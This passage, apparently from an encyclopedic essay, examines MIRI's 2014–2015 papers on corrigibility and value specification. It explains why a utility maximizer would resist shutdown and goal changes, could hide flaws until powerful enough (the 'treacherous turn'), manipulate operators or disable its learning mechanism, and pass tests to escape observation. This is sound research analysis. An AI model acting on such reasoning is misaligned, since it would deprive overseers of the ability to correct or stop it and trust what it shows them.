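# Corrigibility as a safeguard for value specification in MIRI's 2014–2015 papers

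## The papers and the ideas they start from

If people build a machine that may turn out to have the wrong goal, is it more important to get the goal right or to be able to correct the machine afterwards? The question belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want from them. Value specification is the problem of giving a system goals that match what people want, whether programmers write the goals by hand or the system learns them. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist what its makers regard as correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals. (An agent, in this literature, is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal.)

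The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the term corrigibility in 2014 and worked on both problems in a series of papers over the following months. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the introduction to the collected papers, MIRI says its mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human machine intelligence has a positive impact, and acknowledges that such machines may be many decades away. Because there was no such machine to test, the authors worked with arguments, definitions and small mathematical models.

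### The publications

The corrigibility report came out in October 2014. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presented it as opening a new problem area in "Friendly AI research", the institute's name for the work at the time. Three of the four authors, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, made up MIRI's research team. The fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper then appeared at a workshop on AI and ethics at the January 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, so citations usually give it as Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), *Corrigibility*. Armstrong had a companion paper at the same workshop.

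*Corrigibility* is one of six papers that support *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, an overview by Soares and Fallenstein (2014). The overview is MIRI technical report 2014–8, and its subtitle calls it a technical research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein take the term "superintelligence" from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Four of the other supporting papers concern how an idealized agent should reason. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015) asks how a machine could learn what to value. It completed the set in January 2015, according to MIRI's *New report*.

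Two of these texts exist in more than one version. Soares revised *The Value Learning Problem* for another workshop in 2016. In July of that year, MIRI announced that the agenda would appear in a Springer anthology in 2017 under a new title, to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that the institute planned to pursue in parallel. The revised text, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), keeps the old report number, so a quotation from "the 2014 agenda" can come from either version. The versions differ mostly in wording. The section headed "The Value Learning Problem" was given a broader name, "Value Specification". The original describes mistakes "in the initial version" as inevitable, and the revision changes that phrase to "in early AI systems".

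### Expected utility maximization

All of these authors reason about an idealized machine, the expected utility maximizer. A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number. For each action open to it, the machine multiplies the number of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total:

expected utility of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o*, given *a*) × U(*o*)

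The computer scientist Steve Omohundro's standard example, given in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. Suppose its utility U is the number of games won, and the robot can enter one of two tournaments. In the small one it is certain to win 5 games. In the large one it has an even chance of winning 12 games or none. The expected utility is 5 for the small tournament and 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 for the large one, so the robot enters the large one. U has no term for the owner's wishes, so the robot would do this even if its owner would rather stay at home.

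The usual reason for modelling a future machine in this way is a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Omohundro (2009) gives an informal version in *AGI-08 Talk*, in which an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or else be open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Every leg counts as an improvement, so the traveller drives in circles until the fuel runs out. Omohundro then argues that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove those that were easy to fix, and so would come to resemble an expected-utility maximizer. This prediction does not follow from the theorem, and he supports it by comparison with markets and natural selection, where exploitable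 behaviour is also a disadvantage.

### Why a maximizer resists correction

Suppose the chess robot's makers decide that checkers should count as well. If they leave U alone, the robot expects to win 100 games of chess in the coming year. If they change U, it will divide its time and win 50 games of chess and 80 of checkers. Under the new function, changing U is better, with 130 points to 100. But the robot has to decide now whether to allow the change, using its current function, which gives 50 points for changing U and 100 for leaving it alone. Even if the robot won ten fewer games because it spent time blocking the programmers, blocking them would still score higher, 90 to 50.

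Whatever utility function U a machine maximizes, a future in which it goes on maximizing U will usually score higher on U than one in which it maximizes something else, so changing its utility function is a loss by the standard of U. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, listed preserving the utility function among the "drives" of advanced AI systems, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the same argument under the heading "goal-content integrity", a phrase that Soares and colleagues credit to Omohundro. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that people file their tax returns without any drive to file them; they do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want. He also limited the argument to final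 goals, since a machine will readily drop a subgoal when it learns of a better route.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Omohundro reports that when nervous onlookers ask about safety, roboticists commonly answer that they can always unplug the machine. But an unplugged robot can't win games, so an action that prevents the unplugging scores higher than one that allows it, even if the robot has no fear of death and places no value on its own survival.

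Soares and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily defer to its makers, even if it understood that they had meant something else. Suppose the makers intended a different function, U\*, and the machine finds this out. Its utility function is still U, and switching to U\* scores poorly under U. In the chess example, the robot may know that checkers was always meant to count, but the scores are still 100 and 50. Soares draws a parallel with people, who have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction but have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

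A machine's knowledge of its makers' intentions can even make matters worse, because a machine that expects to be corrected has a reason to hide that it needs correction. In what Soares and colleagues call particularly egregious cases, it could maximize U\* only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction, then switch to maximizing U. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn".

The problem remains if the machine learns its values instead of starting with a finished set. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, the companion paper from the workshop, says that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it is learning others. These can affect how willing it is to learn and whether it tries to manipulate the process. Soares gives the example of a half-trained system that assigns high utility to outcomes full of cheap animatronic figures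 that mimic happy people. The system predicts that more training data will lower that rating and that it will then build fewer figures. If it can remove the part of itself that learns values, doing so may well be the better action by its present ratings.

The argument's proponents list several exceptions. In his talk, Omohundro says a machine might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or adopt a taste for retaliation, despite its disadvantages, and reveal it to deter attackers. He later added that a system facing destruction may agree to a change that preserves some of its original goals. Bostrom's list includes agents with preferences about their own goals, such as an agent whose final goal is to become compassionate. This exception matters most for corrigibility because it shows that resistance to goal changes results from what most utility functions leave out, and that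 an agent with the right kind of utility function might not resist.

These problems also arise only when a system has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling its shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the shutdown button, or building a new agent without one. Soares and colleagues observe that programmers who found a bug in 2015 could still simply stop a system and modify it as they liked.

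### What "corrigible" means

Against this background Soares and colleagues define a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They set four minimum requirements:

1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notify the programmers of the breakage.
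4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems. It may therefore create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

A machine that only sat still while someone switched it off would satisfy part of the first requirement and perhaps none of the others. The third requires some initiative, and the fourth also covers everything the machine builds. The abstract describes cooperation with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", so the creators' judgment decides what counts as a correction, and a corrigible machine cooperates even when they are mistaken.

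The authors wanted this behaviour to come from the machine's reasons for acting, and they distrusted restraints added from outside. One obvious restraint is a penalty in the utility function for deceiving the programmers. They argue that a machine that still gains from misleading the programmers would search for ways to do so that fall outside the formal definition of "deception", and they consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if it never finds anything. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, which a sensible engineer would not do. They wanted a system in which the incentive to deceive never arises.

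Soares and Fallenstein describe the same aim as finding agents that reason as if they were incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways. This is harder to define than the list of four, and Soares and colleagues admit that they were not close to formalizing it. The mathematics in *Corrigibility* covers a much smaller problem, an agent with a single shutdown button.

### The three challenges

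In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein place corrigibility within a larger programme. They write that researchers must meet three challenges for smarter-than-human machines to have a positive impact: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent assists and cooperates with its programmers as they improve its design. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

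Reliably pursuing a goal is a separate problem, because a powerful search can find solutions that no one foresaw. The agenda gives the example of a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to produce an oscillator circuit. The algorithm's design used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have found this design. The agenda devotes the most space to this challenge, with separate topics on how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, make decisions, handle uncertainty about logical facts, and reason about successors more intelligent than it is. The stated reason is that this challenge offered the most questions that could be worked on at the time.

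Beneficial goals are hard to specify. For example, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, and kidnap people as test subjects. The operators may have meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on a great deal of shared human knowledge that the stated goal leaves out.

The agenda discusses corrigibility, meaning a system's cooperation with correction, under the heading "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs", along with shorter remarks on containing a system and on giving it an incentive to have little effect on the world. The introduction lists this challenge last of the three, but the body covers it second, before value learning, so the order doesn't show how the authors ranked them.

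Taylor et al. (2016), in MIRI's parallel agenda on machine learning, adopt the division between the challenges of value specification and error tolerance but note that the line can be blurry. People want protection from the errors of fallible programmers, and a machine that had fully learned what people want would also have learned that they want this protection.

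## The case for treating corrigibility as a safeguard

The clearest ranking of value specification and corrigibility is in the last sentence of *The Value Learning Problem*, where Soares writes that "all other precautions exist to prevent disaster", while value learning "could enable success". Shortly before, he lists corrigibility among those precautions. This suggests that the papers aim to specify the right goal and treat corrigibility as a safeguard that protects people if the goal turns out to be wrong.

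One sentence by one author is weak evidence for treating corrigibility as a safeguard. The other papers add more evidence, but several passages give corrigibility a larger role than a safeguard usually has.

### Preventing disaster and enabling success

The argument starts from the premise that a machine's benefit depends on its goals. A machine that cures cancer does good because it pursues a cure, and its reliability and willingness to accept correction are worth little unless that goal is worth pursuing. Soares and Fallenstein open the agenda's section on value learning by arguing that even a highly reliable, error-tolerant design does not guarantee a positive impact, because the benefit "still depends entirely" on whether the system has appropriate goals.

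If the cancer-curing system in MIRI's example is corrigible, its operators can switch it off when it starts kidnapping people. That stops the kidnapping but doesn't produce a cure. At best, shutdown returns the world to roughly where it was before anyone switched the system on.

Suppose, for illustration, that the programmers have a 20% chance of giving their machine the right goal, and that a machine with the wrong goal causes a disaster unless someone stops it. If the machine resists correction, the chance of success is 20% and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it always accepts correction and the programmers notice the problem in time, the chance of disaster falls to zero, but the chance of success is still 20%. The remaining 80% is the chance of neither success nor disaster. To raise the chance of success on a single attempt, the programmers have to get better at choosing or teaching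 the goal.

Soares argues that a superintelligent machine would need detailed knowledge of what people value, and the motivation to act on it, to carry out even simple tasks safely. Such a machine would be useful because it could find plans that its programmers never imagined, but those plans may have side effects that nobody imagined either. He doesn't aim this argument at corrigibility, but it is also an answer to the suggestion that the operators of a corrigible machine could steer it to good results themselves, by stopping it whenever it went wrong and telling it what to do instead.

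His other answer is that a system's creators may want the wrong thing. If early superintelligent systems are aligned, he expects very small groups of people to control them, and he regards this as a serious moral hazard. A system with significant control over the future should act in the interests of all humanity, and perhaps of all sapient beings. Corrigibility can't ensure this, because the creators decide what counts as correction.

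Soares also describes how the precautions should back one another up. The structure of the goal system should remove any incentive to manipulate the operators or resist shutdown. The system's model of the world and its decision procedure should be transparent, so that the operators can watch for manipulation anyway. In case the system escapes, it might also be "domestic", Bostrom's term for a system whose goals lead it to have a low impact on the world.

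Testing cannot replace these precautions. Programmers who overlook a dimension of value in the training data will probably overlook it in the tests too. And a system that knows it is under observation may pass every test because that is its only way out of the test environment.

All of this fits the safeguard reading, but engineers usually want a safeguard to be independent of the part that may fail. Soares puts corrigibility in the structure of the goal system, which is also where the error may be. He acknowledges that if the goal system fails, the other safety measures may face superintelligent opposition. So programmers who cannot write a correct goal must still get the corrigible part right. The safeguard reading must therefore also assume that corrigibility is easier to get right than values are. None of the three papers argues for this assumption, and Soares and colleagues could not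 solve even the problem of a single shutdown button.

### Errors that the authors expected

The MIRI researchers wanted this safeguard because they expected errors, rather than as a precaution against something unlikely. Soares and Fallenstein close their discussion of error tolerance by asking for designs that programmers can update and modify during development, so that "the inevitable human errors do not lead to catastrophe".

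Soares and colleagues make the slightly more cautious claim that, as goals grow more complex, programmers are increasingly unlikely to specify them perfectly on the first try. They build this expectation into their mathematical model by treating the programmers' utility function, U_N, as only a "first stab" at the programmers' goals, potentially flawed and therefore untrusted.

If errors are this likely, correction is a normal stage of development, and the numbers above leave out something important. They gave the programmers one attempt. A machine that accepts correction lets them try again. With five independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

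1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

In this calculation, corrigibility more than triples the chance of success, whereas a pure safeguard would not change it. The calculation overstates the benefit by assuming that the programmers catch every failure in time, and understates it by assuming that they learn nothing between attempts. Value specification still matters, because more attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success.

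Soares and Fallenstein seem to have had this use of corrigibility in mind as well, since their third challenge concerns cooperation while the programmers improve the design. Soares's contrast is too sharp, because a machine that accepts correction both prevents disaster and makes success more likely.

### Corrigibility as a precondition

Soares and colleagues think that failing to make an agent corrigible is sufficient reason to give up on a project, an approach or a methodology if the agent is "intended to attain significant autonomy". None of the papers sets a comparable rule for failing to make progress on value learning, although Soares calls value learning critically important.

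Corrigibility can be strictly required and still be a safeguard rather than the aim, just as an airline will ground an aircraft with failed brakes even though braking is not the purpose of the flight. We would expect a strict rule from people who thought an uncorrected error could be catastrophic. But the rule excludes a weaker version of the safeguard reading, in which developers could leave corrigibility out if they felt confident enough about the goal.

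Soares and Fallenstein also use corrigibility as their example of research that people could not safely leave to machines. They expected that smarter-than-human systems might do much of the work on the way to superintelligence, provided people could trust the results. Human researchers should therefore concentrate on the work they could not safely hand over. An agent with incentives to manipulate and deceive can hardly be trusted to design agents without those incentives. Computer vision is different because an intelligent agent would have its own reasons to improve the tools it uses to model the world.

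Value learning is a less clear case. Soares and Fallenstein believe that all the topics in their agenda, including value learning, are difficult to delegate. But they also want the machine to use some of its intelligence to help. They note that it doesn't take a detailed understanding of the human psyche to work out that people care more about whether human-shaped things are really human than about whether there is a breeze. People could rely on such help only if the machine wasn't trying to mislead them, so they would need at least some corrigibility first.

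The dependence is most direct in section 3.1 of *The Value Learning Problem*, titled "Corrigibility", where Soares raises his first difficulty with learning values from labelled examples. The half-trained system in his animatronics example may remove its own learning mechanism before new data can correct it. If programmers tried to protect the mechanism with code that the system is not supposed to modify, Soares thinks the protection would be hard to trust once the system was powerful enough to model itself and consider changing itself. He wants the system to give a poor rating to any action that removes the mechanism, even when the action is available. He cites *Corrigibility* for preliminary work on this and adds that no complete proposals exist.

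More ambitious kinds of learning increase the need for corrigibility. Soares considers a system that would learn from labelled data how to model its operators and act on their intentions, instead of having this procedure programmed by hand. He expects this approach to depend heavily on corrigibility and on the system's ability to behave cautiously when it is uncertain.

Learning values does not by itself make an agent corrigible. An agent that is uncertain about moral questions could learn values by observation, but Soares and Fallenstein object that it would still have an incentive to resist changes to the framework in which it learns. More data may correct a machine's wrong conclusion about what people value. But if the programmers made a mistake in the rules by which data change the machine's values, the machine will interpret new data by the same faulty rules, so the programmers have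 to change the rules themselves. A corrigible learner would let them do this while still learning from data.

Section 3.1 is stronger evidence against the safeguard reading than the rule about abandoning projects. A safeguard can be compulsory without helping to produce the benefit. But in Section 3.1, a machine that lacks one element of corrigibility may never acquire the right values, so corrigibility is part of how value learning succeeds.

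### Benefit, sequence and effort

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if one asks separately where the benefit comes from, what has to be in place first, and what the researchers worked on.

The texts explicitly identify appropriate goals as the main source of the benefit. Soares's closing sentence and the agenda's remark about error-tolerant designs agree on this, and nothing in *Corrigibility* contradicts it. Soares and colleagues never claim that corrigibility would produce a good outcome by itself. Even in their model of shutdown, they want an agent that pursues the programmers' goals unless someone presses the button.

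Evidence from several passages favours putting corrigibility before value learning, though no passage states this as a general rule. Soares and colleagues think it important to understand reasoning that allows correction before anyone develops systems able to resist or deceive their programmers. A value learner needs some corrigibility to go on learning, and people need a machine to be corrigible before they can trust its research. The order can't be strict, because a machine must have some goal before there is anything to correct. The likeliest sequence is a rough first goal, then dependable correction, then better goals, which would explain why Soares and colleagues gave their model an untrusted U_N. Reliable reasoning arguably comes before all of these, since Soares and Fallenstein describe an architecture that reliably pursues its goals as one that is "alignable in the first place".

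As for research effort, neither value learning nor corrigibility led. The figures below come from the original agenda and its supporting papers.

| Challenge | Length in the agenda | Open problems listed | Supporting papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent design | about 6 pages | 8 | 4 |
| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | about 1 page | 3 | 1 |
| Value learning | about 1 page | 4 (one of them philosophical) | 1 |

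These shares are a poor measure of importance. Soares and Fallenstein looked for topics that offered a chance of immediate progress, that few people were already studying, that would help with alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely delegate. They anticipated the objection that alignment research should focus on constraining AI or on value learning, and replied with an analogy to chess. No chess program searches every continuation of a game, but designing a reliable one would be very difficult without first understanding search trees and backtracking. Similarly, they hoped that idealized theories of reasoning would supply the concepts needed to judge practical systems.

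Soares gives an even clearer sign that the research effort spent on a problem did not reflect its importance. He wrote that the ability to infer what people prefer and act accordingly seemed "critical in the long run, but hard to make immediate research progress upon". On the safeguard reading, this capability matters most.

### Precursors from 2001 to 2014

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on how goals relate to protection against error since MIRI's early years, when it was called the Singularity Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, which covers both sides of the contrast Soares later drew. The book deals mainly with the design of friendly goal systems rather than the content of the goals, as the Alignment Forum's entry *Creating Friendly AI* points out. Yudkowsky rejected solutions that rely on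 a machine's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force.

Yudkowsky's picture of error tolerance was quite different from corrigibility. He began with a perfect Friendly AI, which would do the friendly thing even if one programmer was mistaken about what that was. A "truly perfect" one would do so even if all of them were mistaken. If a later researcher worked out a better philosophy of Friendly AI, the machine would be smart enough to redesign itself to match. He even wanted a machine whose philosophy people would be more inclined to trust than that of its original programmers.

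A machine of this sort repairs its programmers' mistakes by its own judgment, whereas a corrigible machine accepts correction even from programmers who are mistaken. Yudkowsky warned that he was describing an ideal that left design compromises aside, and he thought a real Friendly AI should be sensitive to its programmers' intentions. Still, the ideal machine's own good sense about goals protects against a wrong goal, so a separate safeguard would add little.

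Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguished sharply between what people want from a machine and what researchers should work on. "Friendliness is the end; FAI theory is the means," he wrote, and he compared the difference to that between explaining why you want to fly to London and explaining a Boeing 747. He divided the work into three problems and ranked them by theoretical difficulty:

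- Keeping a well-specified goal constant while a machine modifies itself, which he thought relatively straightforward in theory.
- Choosing something nice for the machine to do, which he placed about midway.
- Designing a framework for the goal that does not automatically wipe out the human species, which he called the hard part.

The purpose of the whole project was to do something nice, but Yudkowsky did not think deciding what that should be was the hardest part or the one people needed to solve right away. He found arguments about it easy, fun and distracting. Ten years before the agenda, he was already treating where the benefit would come from and what to work on first as separate questions.

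Yudkowsky proposed humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" as the machine's goal. This was roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes agreed. As a safeguard, if a young Friendly AI's predictions of these wishes became too uncertain or contradictory, it should not guess but leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown. Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to "fail visibly and safely" if human wishes proved too chaotic.

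This precaution anticipates the shutdown button, but the machine itself decides to stop, when it detects trouble in its own calculations. The corrigibility research of 2014 covers a case that the precaution misses, in which the machine is confident but its programmers think something is wrong.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes between limiting what a machine can do and choosing what it is motivated to do. Soares and Fallenstein cite it on both the difficulty of restricting a superintelligent agent's actions and the need to build agents that learn what to value. They doubted that containment would hold against a system with incentives to escape, since it might use its hardware and software in ways nobody had anticipated. Corrigibility belongs with the choice of motivation in Bostrom's division, because they wanted a machine with no incentive to resist correction. But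 people would want corrigibility for much the same reason they might want containment, which is to keep a dangerous machine under control. This may be why it fits awkwardly into a choice between values and safeguards.

### What changed in the revised agenda

The revised agenda keeps the three challenges in the same order and defines the technical problem of corrigibility in the same words. The section on value specification has a new heading but still presents value learning as the way to proceed. The more revealing changes are to individual sentences.

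In the original, the benefit depended "entirely" on appropriate goals. MIRI's revision reads "the effects of the system still depend upon whether it is pursuing appropriate goals". Dropping "entirely" leaves more room for other influences. The revision also shifts from the goals that programmers give a system to the goals it actually pursues, which may differ. Read alone, this looks like a slight retreat from the view that values decide everything, but MIRI strengthened a footnote in the same section. The original footnote described a solution to the value learning problem as "important" whatever one's philosophical view of which goals are ethical, and MIRI changed this to "a practical necessity".

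The passage on delegation changed more. MIRI replaced corrigibility research with error-tolerant design in general as its example of work that machines cannot safely do. It also extended the claim to say that people cannot safely delegate *any* AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that has incentives to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Specifying values is one such problem, so the revision strengthens the case for first solving at least the part of corrigibility that involves removing those incentives.

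On the other hand, the revision omits a sentence in which Soares and Fallenstein imagined how chagrined researchers would be if, a few decades later, they urgently needed a "mature theory of corrigibility" and found the field as immature as it was in 2014. The sentence was part of an appeal to start work early that was rewritten and shortened, so it may have been cut for style. The edits are small and point in different directions, and they do not show that MIRI had already begun to shift its emphasis toward corrigibility, which later became a main target.

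## How hard the papers took value specification to be

Soares titled the second section of *The Value Learning Problem* "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", and in the later sections he finds problems with every indirect method he considers. The MIRI researchers therefore expected the benefit of a superintelligent machine to come from something nobody knew how to do. Whether this undermines their ranking depends on how hard they thought the task was and which part they found hard.

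### Writing the goal by hand

Soares starts with simple goals that sound attractive. In 2007, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a machine would be curious and creative if it sought out observations with regularities that it did not yet know but could learn quickly. But the machine could meet this goal more easily by building devices that encrypt very regular data, watching the scrambled output for a long time, and then revealing the key to itself. The apparent noise would turn into a simple pattern, which would score very well without producing any art or science.

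In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then having a powerful machine bring about as much recognized happiness as possible. The animatronic figures in Soares's examples come from this proposal, whose flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. Soares explains the flaw by placing possible worlds on three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Most human experience lies in one small region, where nearly all of these objects are people about two metres tall. Hibbard's goal depends only on the number. For illustration, 70 tonnes of material would make up 1,000 people of 70 kilograms each or 70 million dolls of one gram, so the dolls would score 70,000 times higher despite having no moral worth.

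Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system that optimizes only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In linear programming, where the objective and the constraints are all linear, the best solution provably lies at a corner of the region the constraints allow (or along an edge that includes its corners). By analogy, though without a proof, Soares thinks other goals tend to behave the same way for "intuitively similar reasons".

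Many people's first response is to patch the goal. They would require that the happiness belong to real humans, so that the machine doesn't build animatronics, and then forbid drugs, so that it doesn't drug the humans instead. But the machine would still be maximizing the same count, so it would use the easiest method left, such as directly stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares considers it neither feasible nor safe to keep patching until every imagined path to a bad outcome seems blocked. He and his co-authors object to penalties for deception on the same grounds.

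Goals are also hard to check, a problem Soares calls "unforeseen maximums". Programmers can ask whether the best outcome they can think of under a goal would be a good one. But the machine searches a much larger set of outcomes, and the one that scores highest may be a strange one they never considered. A goal can therefore be badly wrong even if it looks right to everyone who examines it.

### Fragility of value

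All this matters more if a slightly wrong goal can lead to a much worse world. Soares relies here on Yudkowsky's fragility of value thesis. According to this thesis, human values are complex, in that they don't all follow from some simple principle. They are also fragile, in that a goal that gets just one of them wrong, for instance by giving freedom too little weight, could deprive people of almost everything of value. Soares says that arguing for the thesis is beyond the scope of his paper, and his conclusion that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible" is conditional on it.

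Other works made the case that human values are complex. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) drew on thought experiments from moral philosophy and on research in psychology and neuroeconomics. The reference entry *Complexity of value* starts from the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake, and says that nobody could encode it in a page of Python. The entry acknowledges that this can't be established for certain without settling what makes something valuable. It relies on the basic intuition that the list has more than one item and that many of the items have no simple definition.

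Fragility is easier to study mathematically. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the goal ends at its minimum, because the robot could have traded anything above the minimum for more of an attribute the goal includes.

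The harm from leaving attributes out of the goal depends on how low those attributes can fall. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the goal is the sum of the first two and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others. Utility is then about 14.1, a loss of roughly 30%, which is bad but not catastrophic. Their main theorem concerns cases in which the loss has no limit. Roughly, it requires that states cannot become ever more extreme while remaining both possible and good, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The person's utility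 then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the goal leaves out.

A goal can also respond to everything that people value and still be wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study a machine whose training guarantees that it disagrees with people about at most a fraction β of possible states. If people consider no state perfect, a goal that leads to the worst possible state can meet this guarantee whenever β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states, because it needs only one wrong rating. In their example, a machine sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible states. It agrees with people about three of them and gives its highest rating to the fourth, in which the trains crash.

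The theorem shows that such a goal can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, it describes a machine that optimizes without limit. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization, for example with a "quantilizer", which picks from some top fraction of the available actions instead of insisting on the best one. Soares mentions limited optimization in a footnote as a promising avenue but doesn't develop the idea. The later mathematics therefore supports the fragility thesis for the kind of machine he had in mind, but that support depends heavily on the machine optimizing without limit.

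### Learning from labelled examples

Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out the cats in a video, but programmers can train a system to recognize them. Soares proposes training a system to learn values in the same way. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the labels would change how the system rates outcomes. He rejects the simpler idea of rewarding the machine, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave as intended only until it could take control of the reward signal. Training on labels carries the danger that a half-trained system might remove its own learning mechanism, and it has two other main difficulties.

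One difficulty is "ontology identification". An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world contains. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamond, and label the training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine then develops a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons rather than atoms. It looks for carbon atoms in its new model and finds none, so every action produces zero diamond under the new physics. Even if it gives the new physics a probability of 99.99%, its choice of action depends only on the remaining 0.01%. It will act as if carbon atoms were basic objects that it had yet to find.

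The problem of translating a goal from an old model to a new one goes back to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written at MIRI under its earlier name. De Blanc tried to automate the translation. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. His program looked for the translation under which each model could best reproduce the other's predictions. The best of ten runs matched the right end of the old corridor to the right end of the new one, as one would hope, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it was not computationally tractable for large ontologies. Four years later, Soares still thought new ideas were needed before anyone could come close to formalizing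 a solution.

The other difficulty is that training data always fit more than one rule. In an old machine-learning parable, a program learns to tell photographs of empty woods from photographs of woods with a hidden tank. It does very well at first but fails on new pictures. The photographs without tanks were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, so the program had learned to recognize brightness. Similarly, a machine trained on happy people labeled good and suffering people labeled bad may learn to value anything human-shaped that claims to be happy, since hardly anyone would think to include animatronics with a low rating.

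A safe learner would have to notice which dimensions its training data leave open and ask about them. But Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. Programmers who rely on learning don't have to define each value, but they still have to remember to cover it in the training data. Soares and Fallenstein say that covering every relevant dimension is difficult "for the same reason that specifying human value directly is difficult".

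### Learning from the operator

A machine with a good model of its human operator might work out what to ask, or not need to ask at all. Soares calls such a design "do what I mean". The closest existing method in 2015 was inverse reinforcement learning, in which one agent infers another's goal from its behaviour. Existing versions described a person's preferences in terms of what that person observes, and Soares gives an example where this fails. An operator asks a machine to take a friend in danger to safety. The machine could abandon the friend, report that all is well, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer those observations, though almost nobody would prefer what actually happened.

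For a machine that rates outcomes by the operator's preferences, changing those preferences may also be easier than satisfying them. Its designers can't just forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks influences the operator somehow. Armstrong reports that the incentive to manipulate the learning process can be removed completely for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but that no general agents of this kind were yet known.

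Doing what the operator means might be enough for a task such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions. For larger questions, operators may not know what they mean. One answer is to have the machine work out what they would want if they knew more and had more time to think. Muehlhauser and Helm had recommended theories of this kind in 2012. Soares sees a danger in carrying them out. The machine might search for moral arguments that would change the operators' minds and leave them satisfied with the change, and a powerful search could find arguments that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns. Restricting the search to valid arguments requires a definition of validity, which is part of what people wanted the machine to help with. The operators can't safely supply the definition by labelling examples either, because someone has to read an argument to label it, and if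 the argument is invalid but extremely persuasive, the label will be wrong.

### Writing, knowing and pursuing values

These difficulties belong to three different tasks. The first is writing values down in a form that a machine can use. The second is getting a machine to know what people value, in the sense that its model of the world predicts their judgments. The third is getting it to pursue those values, which means choosing its actions by them. "Value specification" covers all three, and the papers do not consistently distinguish them.

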